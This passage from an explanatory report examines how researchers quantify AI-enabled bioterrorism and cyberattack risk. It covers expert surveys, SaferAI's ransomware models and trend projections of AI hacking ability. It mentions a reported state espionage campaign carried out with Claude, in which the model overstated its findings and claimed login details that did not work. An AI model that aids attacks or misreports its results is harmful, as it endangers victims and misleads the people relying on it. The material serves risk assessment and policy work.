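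The medians agree quite well, but the reviewers had read Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, which probably pulled their answers towards his. The 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in the survey by Williams and colleagues hadn't seen his numbers. According to GovAI, their median was about 0.3% at baseline, rising to about 2% in the most comparable AI scenario, which supports the order of magnitude of Righetti's estimates. But the questions weren't identical, and the check isn't fully independent because Righetti had used other answers from the same survey to set some of his parameters.

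The reviewers also disagreed sharply, which the medians don't show. For some parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to radicalise, and two argued the opposite. One objected that a virus, once made, still has to be turned into a usable weapon, and that even state programmes had to work hard to stabilise theirs. Another wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor", while a third thought AI would have a stronger effect than most people expect.

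Three reviewers declined to raise the attempt rates in the AI scenario, and at least one called the increase too speculative. Without it, the hand calculation falls to 0.69%, close to the reviewers' median of 0.6%. Much of the gap between their estimates and Righetti's could therefore come from this one assumption, though they also expected far fewer people to become capable, with a median of 350,000 compared with his 981,000.

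### Can terrorism risk be quantified?

Many specialists doubt that this kind of calculation is appropriate for terrorism. Engineers can use records of thousands of failures to estimate how often a valve fails. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic of the kind in the model, so the model cannot be tested against past cases. A figure such as 1.05% rests on a series of judgements, though it can look like a measurement.

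Unlike valves, terrorists also respond to events. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and publicity can inspire imitators, so a past average may be of little use for predicting the next decade. Similar models can also produce very different answers. Righetti himself points to two analyses of nuclear terrorism, by Matthew Bunn in 2006 and John Mueller in 2009, that reached opposite views of the danger.

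Breaking a risk into steps and multiplying their probabilities may make the overall estimate too low, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and forget that whoever passes one step is more likely to pass the next. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and asked for overall judgements as well as individual parameters, but some still found it hard to separate operational success from laboratory success.

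He replies to the sceptics that officials and companies have to decide anyway. Someone who calls the risk "remote" or "serious" has also made assumptions about how many people would try and how many would succeed, but hasn't written them down. A model makes those assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute one of them instead of the whole conclusion. In this case it shows that the disagreement is mostly about laboratory skill, motivation and whether a suitable virus exists, and hardly at all about the number of biology graduates. The literature he cites recommends simple models, a range of expert opinions and a written discussion alongside the numbers, and his report follows that advice.

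This is a good reason to build the model, but a weaker reason to treat its output as a measurement. The inconsistency over attempt rates, for example, came to light only because Righetti published his numbers. But it also shows that the estimated level of risk can support few conclusions. Righetti concludes that the AI scenario, which adds about 12,000 deaths a year, would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. With attempt rates 30 times lower, the scenario would add only about 400 deaths a year.

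Larger laboratory trials would improve the estimate of L, and realistic tests of suppliers and safeguards would improve the estimate of O. Righetti expects much less progress on estimating motivation, at least in public research. Governments may know of plots that never reached the press, and he thinks they have the best chance of estimating how many people would try.

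## Models of the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Unlike models of bioterrorism, models of cyberattacks can draw on police reports, company surveys and traced ransom payments, which cover thousands of attacks a year. In December 2025, SaferAI used such records to model nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The models use an AI system's scores on two benchmarks to calculate expected damage in dollars per year.

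The results suggest that the AI of late 2025 increased the damage in seven of the nine scenarios. But human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI used a language model to simulate experts.

### The method in six steps

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues, who describe the full procedure, count 560 possible combinations. SaferAI dropped those that were unrealistic, historically rare, nearly identical to others or unlikely to change much with AI. The remaining nine range from an amateur tricking a company into paying an invoice to the wrong account, to a state agency stealing weapons designs.

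The researchers then break each attack into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types. A scenario includes only the stages an attacker must complete for the attack to succeed. Narrow stages are easier to match to a benchmark, but they limit the estimate to one route, and real attackers may take another.

The third step is to estimate the damage if attackers had no useful AI. The researchers take the figures from past records and ask a specialist to check them. To test this check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

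Next, they choose benchmarks as indicators of what AI can do. SaferAI considered 24 and kept Cybench and BountyBench, mainly because many of the others used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system for grading. Some factors in the model are poorly matched to their benchmark. For example, the model makes the chance that a victim pays a ransom depend on the Cybench score, though SaferAI acknowledges that neither benchmark suits this factor.

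In the fifth step, experts estimate how much AI would change each factor. They see a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. They then estimate, for instance, the probability that a criminal group with that system would pass a given stage.

Murray and colleagues had tested this kind of question in a March 2025 pilot about one stage of an attack on a large US company, in which the attackers make and install malicious software. They told the experts that a criminal group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with AI that had mastered Cybench. Only seven experts answered every question, they disagreed widely, and the researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The pilot showed that experts can produce such estimates, but it couldn't show whether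 the estimates were right.

For the full study, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in rounds, using the Delphi method. Each expert first answered alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons online and revised their answers separately, without having to agree. SaferAI didn't repeat the exercise for all nine scenarios because one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert.

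The last step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box contains an uncertain quantity and an arrow from one box to another means that the second quantity depends on the first. Arrows lead from the benchmark scores to the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of passing each stage and the damage, so entering a higher score changes all of these. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values for every box 100,000 times. Each draw uses a single expert's estimates, so it never multiplies a pessimistic expert's number of attackers by an optimistic expert's damage estimate.

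### Ransomware against smaller companies

The one scenario with human estimates concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The groups also steal data and threaten to publish it.

SaferAI starts with roughly 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks and estimates that 200 of them are groups of this size. It then multiplies the 200 by the shares that target such companies (40%), both lock and steal data (40%), and break in through flaws in internet-facing software (29%), which leaves about ten groups.

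Three ways of estimating how many attacks each group attempts per year gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers settled on 200. Attackers can fail at nine stages, each with a success rate between 50% and 90%, so only 6.4% of attempts succeed. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.65 million in recovery and an average of $0.165 million in ransom, which 30% of victims pay. The baseline is therefore 10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

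To add AI to the model, the researchers had to convert benchmark scores into a level of ability. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones. The experts were therefore judging a hypothetical system, though some simplification of this kind is unavoidable if they are to judge one task at a time.

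The table shows the most likely value of each factor according to the simulated experts. The products in the last row are simple multiplications.

| | No useful AI | AI of late 2025 | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
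| **Damage per year** | **$102 million** | **$258 million** | **$590 million** |

The chance of success rises more than any other factor, and it only slightly more than doubles at saturation. But the four changes multiply, so together they make the damage nearly six times as high.

SaferAI's simulation gives different totals, most commonly $103 million a year with the AI of late 2025 and $196 million at saturation. The $103 million can't be compared with the baseline of $102 million to measure what AI added, because the baseline is a product of most likely values, while the simulation also draws many lower success rates for individual stages. A few low rates are enough to make the overall chance of success very small. The simulation's most common overall success rate with the AI of late 2025 is 1.6%, compared with 11% in the table.

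The range of results matters more than either total. With the AI of late 2025, 90% of the simulated results lie between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year. At saturation, 90% lie between $30 million and $2.9 billion.

### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025, and higher still with AI that saturated the benchmarks. The 2025 level of AI made the most difference in the scenario where amateurs use fake payment details, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at writing personalised emails and researching victims. This is also one of the scenarios that the two benchmarks fit worst, since neither tests the ability to deceive people.

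The main cause of the increase in risk was a higher chance of success in some scenarios, and more attackers or more damage per attack in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attacks attract more attention from the police. Neither amateurs nor skilled groups consistently gained more from AI. A safety policy that covered only new attackers, or only better attacks, would miss part of the risk in these models.

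In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. A range that leaves out a few extremely costly attacks lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. At least part of the apparent fall therefore comes from the narrower ranges, which may also have made some of the increases too small.

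SaferAI says nobody should base decisions on the models' exact numbers yet. It recommends using the models for comparisons, such as to judge which attacks or stages deserve attention first. These comparisons can also be wrong, because an error that affects some scenarios more than others can change their order.

### Human and simulated experts

The simulated experts were five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given a description of a different professional background, such as network defence or intelligence analysis. In the ransomware scenario, their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, their estimates were up to 70% lower.

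The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities, since a quantity such as the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit. Some argued that AI would let new groups become attackers. Others replied that the main barriers are money and reputation, since an established ransomware network may demand a deposit from anyone who wants to join. Measuring how well an AI system solves hacking puzzles doesn't show which side is right.

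These differences compound, so the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also assigned higher probabilities to extreme losses as AI improved. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, SaferAI's results for them are too low.

Part of the gap may arise because the two groups' estimates for the AI of late 2025 refer to different tasks, since the human experts judged five tasks per benchmark and the simulated experts ten. For BountyBench, the human estimate uses a task that the paper's text ranks 13th, just below the cut-off at 14, but its table ranks 16th, above the cut-off. On Cybench, however, the human experts' task was easier than the simulated experts' task, so the task differences on the two benchmarks would affect the gap in opposite directions.

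Neither the human experts nor the simulated ones were fully consistent. One human expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every task. The simulated experts sometimes predicted that better AI would help attackers less. In the ransomware scenario, their most likely value for the chance that a victim pays rises from 30% to 34% with the AI of late 2025, then drops back to 30% at saturation. One specialist checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values. Even if the simulated and human experts agreed, both could still be wrong about real attacks.

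### What "saturated" means in 2026

When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, saturation was still hypothetical. Leading models have since completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company and its hardened range, both of which are harder than most Cybench puzzles. The last column of the table probably now describes the strongest AI better than the middle column does.

The $590 million estimate is not a forecast for 2026, because SaferAI assumed that every attacker in a scenario has full access to the AI and uses it without safeguards. Companies now restrict access to their most capable cyber models, and criminals may take time to adopt the models they can get. The estimates also assume that defences stay as they were in 2025.

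In another respect, the last column may be too low. The questions put to the experts stopped at the hardest benchmark tasks, so the risk model produces the same estimate for AI that barely solves those tasks and AI that can do far more. SaferAI would need harder benchmarks and a new round of expert estimates to account for further progress.

The experts also had to guess which other abilities a high-scoring AI system would have. Several doubted that a system trained to excel at technical tasks would be equally good at negotiating a ransom. Now that such systems exist, researchers could check some of these guesses by testing the systems directly on each stage of an attack, instead of relying on their results on puzzles.

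### Comparison with recorded attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. According to the company, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and the attackers broke into a small number of the targets. Weeks later, SaferAI published a model in which AI of that generation reduced the harm from state espionage.

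The campaign is evidence against taking that result literally, but doesn't refute it. SaferAI's scenario involves the most capable kind of state agency, a large weapons contractor and malware that constantly rewrites itself. The campaign also partly supported the simulated experts' reasoning, since Anthropic found that Claude had overstated its findings and claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. Nobody knows how many of the targets the group would have broken into without AI.

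Analysts can at least check cyber models often against recorded attacks. The ransomware baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year, rising to about 280 with the AI of late 2025 and 620 at saturation. With complete records, an analyst could see a change of that size within a year. Righetti's bioterrorism model, by contrast, gives a 90% chance of no epidemic in the next ten years even in the AI scenario.

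SaferAI compared its baseline with past ransom payments. The scenario's groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling this up to all ransomware attackers gives about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model. The rest is recovery costs, and the estimate for these may be too high because it relies mainly on a survey that asked companies about their most serious attack.

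Incomplete records also affect the formula directly. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and many prefer not to report those. Records seldom include failed attempts, so analysts can't observe a success rate. Counts of "attacks" may include every scan of a company's network. One source gives 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which by SaferAI's calculation would require each attacker to make about 500 a day.

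Attributing a change to AI is even harder. Ransomware varies a lot from year to year for other reasons, such as police operations and victims' willingness to pay. In one large survey, the average ransom payment halved between 2024 and 2025, and average recovery costs fell by nearly half, while AI was improving quickly. The 14% rise in damage per attack that the table shows for late 2025 would be undetectable among swings this large.

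The scenarios are also too narrow to check against overall attack counts. One source counted about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025, or roughly 10,000 a year. If attacks in SaferAI's scenario rose from 128 to 620 and nothing else changed, the total would grow by only 5%. Checking the model would require records that identify the victim's size, the type of attacker and how the attacker got in.

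An attack may also leave no sign that AI was involved, because victims see the break-in but not the tools the attackers used to prepare it. An AI company can study misuse of its own service, as Anthropic did, but it can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Researchers at Google have used more than 12,000 recorded incidents to study how attackers use AI, but Murray and colleagues judged incident reports too scarce to estimate the factors in their models. Past incidents are also weak evidence of what a new AI system can do.

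### Defenders with the same tools

In SaferAI's models, only the attackers use AI. The researchers expect attackers to adopt it faster than defenders, and leave modelling the defenders' response to future work. BountyBench also tests defence, but SaferAI used only its scores for finding flaws.

According to the formula, defenders could cancel the increase in risk from the AI of late 2025 by reducing only the attackers' chance of getting into the network, from 66% to about 27%. Reducing the attackers' chance of success at each of the nine stages by about a tenth would have the same effect. At saturation, the reduction at each stage would have to be a little over a sixth. Modest improvements throughout a network can therefore offset a large increase in risk, as long as attackers don't move on to less protected companies.

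Whether defenders can achieve this also depends on their basic security practices. Criminals often study a software update to find the flaw it repairs, and a working attack can circulate within a week. Yet about 10% of devices may still lack the update after four months. In the survey data that SaferAI cites, 87% of large companies require a second proof of identity at login, compared with 34% of medium-sized ones. A large company with a security team could use AI to find and repair flaws within days, but a company of 100 people that installs updates months late would still be exposed to attackers who use AI to work faster.

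## Asking experts how risk depends on capability

For the models of bioterrorism and ransomware, experts supplied some of the inputs and the researchers calculated the risk. Researchers can also ask people to estimate the risk directly, and then ask how their estimate would change if AI had a specific capability. This takes less work than building a model, and people can consider factors that a model leaves out.

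The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked experts how biological risk depends on AI capability. In its first survey, the median expert put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test. AI matched them within months, years before most respondents expected. In the second survey, forecasters predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial and greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do.

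### Conditional forecasts

In a conditional forecast, a person estimates the probability of an event, then estimates it again assuming that something else has happened. Suppose a police officer sees a 10% chance that burglaries will double next year, and a 30% chance if the lock app passes its exam by March. A colleague says 1% and 3%. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but both triple if the app passes. Comparing each person's two answers therefore shows how much they think the exam result would change the risk, even when people disagree about the baseline.

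But a tripling doesn't mean that the app would cause the extra burglaries. If it passed by March, other burglary tools would probably have improved quickly too, and the officers may have included those in their estimates. Similarly, an expert told to assume that AI matches top virologists very soon may also assume that AI has advanced unexpectedly fast in every field. A rule that blocked only the virology ability might then reduce the risk by much less than the difference between the expert's two answers.

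The first answer also isn't an estimate for a world without the capability. It is an average over both possibilities:

Overall risk = P × risk with the capability + (1 − P) × risk without it

P is the probability that the capability arrives in time. An expert who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability can't consistently put P above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If P is 10%, the risk without the capability is about 0.17%, so the capability multiplies the risk by nine rather than five. (Group medians don't have to fit this equation exactly.)

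### The first survey

Williams and colleagues recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty at leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

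Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios, each supposing that AI achieved a particular result in an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and some other scenarios produced similar increases.

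In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and the experts' median risk estimate was 1.25%. This is slightly lower than the figure for the written test, which is strange because the practical ability would be far more useful to an attacker. The gap is small enough to be noise, but the experts evidently didn't find the practical result much more alarming than the test score. They may have assumed that AI that did so well on the test could also coach people through the work.

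The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the superforecasters' results as similar but gives no separate figures for them. Its chart shows a 95% confidence interval for each of the experts' medians. These intervals indicate how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how much individual experts disagree.

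Individual forecasters can disagree very widely on such questions. In the second survey, which asked about a similar outcome, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% (one outbreak in 20,000 years) or less, and a quarter gave 1% (one in 100 years) or more.

### After AI passed the test

In April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published results for OpenAI's o3. It scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the average score of individual specialists, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Williams and colleagues compared models with teams of virologists and found that AI had already crossed the threshold in their survey question. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030.

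TIME reported the finding under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". But the experts had predicted the risk if AI passed a test that most of them thought was years away. After learning that a commercial chatbot had passed, they might raise their estimate of the risk or decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed.

The second survey took place after o3's result. If forecasters had responded to that result as the first group's answers implied, the median risk estimate would have been close to 1.5%, but it was again 0.3%. This comparison is suggestive at best, because superforecasters made up a larger share of the second group, the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, and some respondents may not have known about the result. The proper test would be to ask the original respondents again, and the institute told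 TIME it planned to do so.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

For the second survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict what share of Active Site's novices would complete all three core tasks. The table shows the median forecasts and the actual results. The last column shows the difference between the two medians.

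| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Hong and colleagues had been even more optimistic than the median forecaster when they planned the trial.

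For people without AI, 12% was a reasonable forecast, because the actual 6.6% is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 15%. With AI, the compatible range is about 1% to 13%, and even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% is above it.

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mainly because they overestimated how often novices would succeed with or without AI. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters, so they were arguably the most sceptical about AI itself. The trial was too small to show which group was right about this ratio. It provides stronger evidence against a large percentage-point gain, which measures how many more people would acquire the skill.

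None of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Parry and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from the respondents. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues consider this order robust, but it was different in up to a quarter of the samples. The virologists' median is the ninth-highest of only 17 answers, so recruiting a few different virologists could have changed it a lot.

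### From laboratory skill to outbreak risk

The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This revision was small, given that the success rate with AI was a fifth of what the median forecaster had predicted.

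Answers to some hypothetical questions help to explain why. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models:

| Success rate with AI in the imagined trial | Median outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the middle row, the success rate without AI stays at 5%, so AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed while the outbreak risk roughly doubles. The three medians lie close to a straight line, which would put the risk at about 0.2% if no novices succeeded. The forecasters therefore seem to attribute much of the existing risk to causes that a trial with novices doesn't measure. These could include trained scientists, states and laboratory accidents, since "human-caused" covered accidental releases too.

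The increase in the survey is similar in size to the one in GovAI's six-parameter model. In the model, a gain of ten percentage points among science graduates on the full task of making a virus adds about 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk. In the survey, a gain of 20 points on the trial's simpler tasks adds 0.4 points. However, the two estimates are for different outcomes, and some of the GovAI model's inputs came from the institute's first survey, so the agreement is weak support for either figure.

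### Two errors in opposite directions

Respondents in the first survey expected AI to reach a benchmark score more than four years later than it did. Those in the second survey greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory. The novices could use o3, one of the models that had reached the benchmark score, but it gave them no detectable help in completing the three core tasks.

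A forecaster could be too cautious about benchmark scores and too confident about the trial, because the two forecasts require different judgments. Predicting a benchmark score requires judging how fast AI companies will improve their models. The trial's result depends on whether a beginner will ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and keep cells alive.

Policymakers would do best to assume that AI will reach benchmark scores earlier than experts forecast. If a government plans to act once AI reaches a certain score, and experts expect that in five years, it should be ready to act much sooner. But the harm that experts associated with the score may not follow immediately after AI reaches it. The estimated rise in risk from 0.3% to 1.5% included an unstated guess about how much a model with that score would help people in practice, and for novices using mid-2025 models that guess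 was probably too high.

Splitting the question in two would make such guesses visible. Experts could first estimate how many novices would succeed with a model that has a given score, and then how much risk would follow if that many succeeded. The second survey came close to this. A laboratory trial can measure how many novices succeed, but the resulting risk would still be a matter of judgement.

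One trial is also not a good enough reason to lower every estimate of practical help. After forecasters saw the results, their median forecast was that 7% of participants with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one successful person in a group of 77, which is far less than the variation expected from chance. The review of the participants' notebooks found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had held people back. Forecasters may therefore now be too cautious about practical help, as they were about benchmarks.

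### Who forecasts better

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate overall, but differed on particular subjects. This larger record gives less reason to prefer superforecasters to specialists than the trial's results alone might suggest. The table covers three of the tournament's questions and the laboratory trial.

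| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | AI reached gold level |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |
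| Novices completing the core tasks with AI | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

In every row, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts. This made them more accurate about green technology and the laboratory trial, but less accurate about AI. Across four AI benchmarks, they assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, while the experts assigned 24.6%. Their greater accuracy about the trial may therefore reflect a habit of expecting little change more than any insight into laboratory work.

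Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. This is a good reason to use a group's median rather than one expert's forecast, and to compare the median with a trend line where one exists, although outbreaks of this kind are too rare to have one.

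The two groups disagree more as the outcome becomes more extreme. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the same tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, and the median biorisk expert gave 3%. For human extinction from such a pathogen, the figures were 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold difference. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that such disagreement makes even human estimates an uncertain baseline for checking estimates from simulated experts.

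### Anchoring and wording

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. A respondent who has written down a baseline of 0.3% will probably adjust from there, and someone asked about thirteen AI capabilities may feel that most of them should raise the estimate. Asking one group for the baseline and another for the conditional estimate would avoid this. But if individual answers differ 200-fold, the difference between two small groups would mostly reflect who happened to be in each.

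Respondents in the second survey also saw each other's forecasts before answering again, and their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together. Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial's results and the other forecasts both contributed to the consensus. We can't tell how much of the consensus came from evidence and how much from respondents moving towards the group. A third group that saw only the trial's results would have helped to separate these effects.

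The meaning of "human-caused" can also change the answer. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024), superforecasters put the probability that COVID-19 had a natural origin at 74%. Someone who assigned the remaining 26% to a laboratory accident and counted no other human-caused pandemic in the past century would have a baseline of about 0.26% a year before considering AI. That baseline would be 1% if they were certain of an accident and zero if they were certain of a natural origin. Some of the disagreement about future risk may therefore come from disagreement about how COVID-19 began.

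The same problem could make a future outbreak hard to classify. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* counts an event if reputable sources find it highly likely that bioengineering caused it, even if the scientific findings are not conclusive. It excludes COVID-19.

### Outcomes too rare to score

The answers about outbreak risk are almost impossible to score, even if the questions are perfectly worded. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of such an epidemic in 2028 and another gives 1.5%. If none occurs, the first gave that outcome a probability of 99.7% and the second 98.5%, so the first did better by a factor of only 1.012. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would also be weak evidence, favouring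 the higher forecast by only 5 to 1.

Higher probabilities are no easier to judge from one case. GovAI cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Neither an attack nor the absence of one by 2010 could have shown that this estimate was wrong.

Experts on biological attacks have few past cases to check their judgements against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore recommends calibration training, in which people learn to match their stated confidence to how often they are right. It also recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as people who understand AI tests.

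Another approach is to trust the people who do best on questions that researchers can score. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who best forecast the trial's results: ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents, and it fell to 0.10% after they saw the trial's results. But half of the group's original answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so a good short-term record gives little guidance on whose estimate of a catastrophe to believe.

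## From capability trends to timelines

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median forecast was not clearly more accurate than a simple extension of the trend. Where a trend exists, extending it is therefore a reasonable way to estimate when AI will reach a capability. In cybersecurity the calculation is simple, but different defensible inputs give dates from January 2027 to October 2030 for the same milestone. Biology has no comparable trend to extend.

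### Three dates

"When will AI be able to do this?" can refer to three dates, and each one answers a different policy question.

| Date | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A leading model first reaches the capability | When must the developer have safeguards ready, and evaluators a test that detects the capability? |
| Anyone can use the capability outside the developer's control | By when must protections that don't depend on AI companies be in place, such as software repairs or DNA synthesis screening? |
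| Serious harm becomes likely | When would an expensive measure start to prevent losses? |

A government that waits for signs of harm before starting on the protections in the second row will be late, because people will already have downloaded the model.

UK AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", illustrates the first two dates. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, completed the attack in April 2026. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI point out that four publicly released closed models had also done so, and that the ability is no longer limited to a small set of models. The two first completions were about three months apart. But Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the gap measured by average steps was about five months. This test can't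 provide the third date, because the network has no defenders and attacking it causes no real harm.

### Extending the cyber trend

If a model's time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a longer horizon is:

Months needed = doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Lyptus Research put the 50% horizon of the best models of February 2026 at about 3 hours. Reaching 40 hours, a working week, takes log₂(40/3) ≈ 3.74 doublings. At the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus found for the period since 2024, this would take about 21 months, until November 2027. At the 9.8-month doubling time since 2019, it would take about 37 months, until February 2029.

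Both doubling times come from the same study. The 9.8-month figure comes from the longer series, which starts with GPT-2 (a horizon of 30 seconds, according to The Decoder) and averages over several generations of technology. The 5.7-month figure covers the period in which companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A forecast that uses 5.7 months assumes that the speed-up will last, while one that uses 9.8 months assumes that it was temporary. So far, results from the newest models provide little evidence that it was temporary.

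Requiring a higher success rate also makes the forecast date later. In the earlier example of a fitted curve, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the same were true here, the models would start from 45 minutes instead of 3 hours and need two more doublings. A larger token budget makes the date earlier, since GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 10.5 hours when it could use 10 million tokens.

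| Starting point | Doubling every 5.7 months | Doubling every 9.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success, 2 million tokens (3 hours) | 21 months (November 2027) | 37 months (February 2029) |
| 80% success, 2 million tokens (45 minutes, assumed) | 33 months (October 2028) | 56 months (October 2030) |
| 50% success, 10 million tokens (10.5 hours) | 11 months (January 2027) | 19 months (September 2027) |

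An error in the starting point adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, however distant the milestone is, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally, here lengthening it by 72%. Errors in the doubling time therefore matter most for forecasts of distant milestones. The bottom row probably understates the pace of progress, because the trend is steeper at a high token limit.

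AISI says that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that the data don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Its prediction about Zero Energy, its hardened range, proved too cautious. Engadget quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The Jakarta Post reports that AISI now sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. That is a fair description of the data, but a trend line fitted to past models would look the same shortly before a slowdown.

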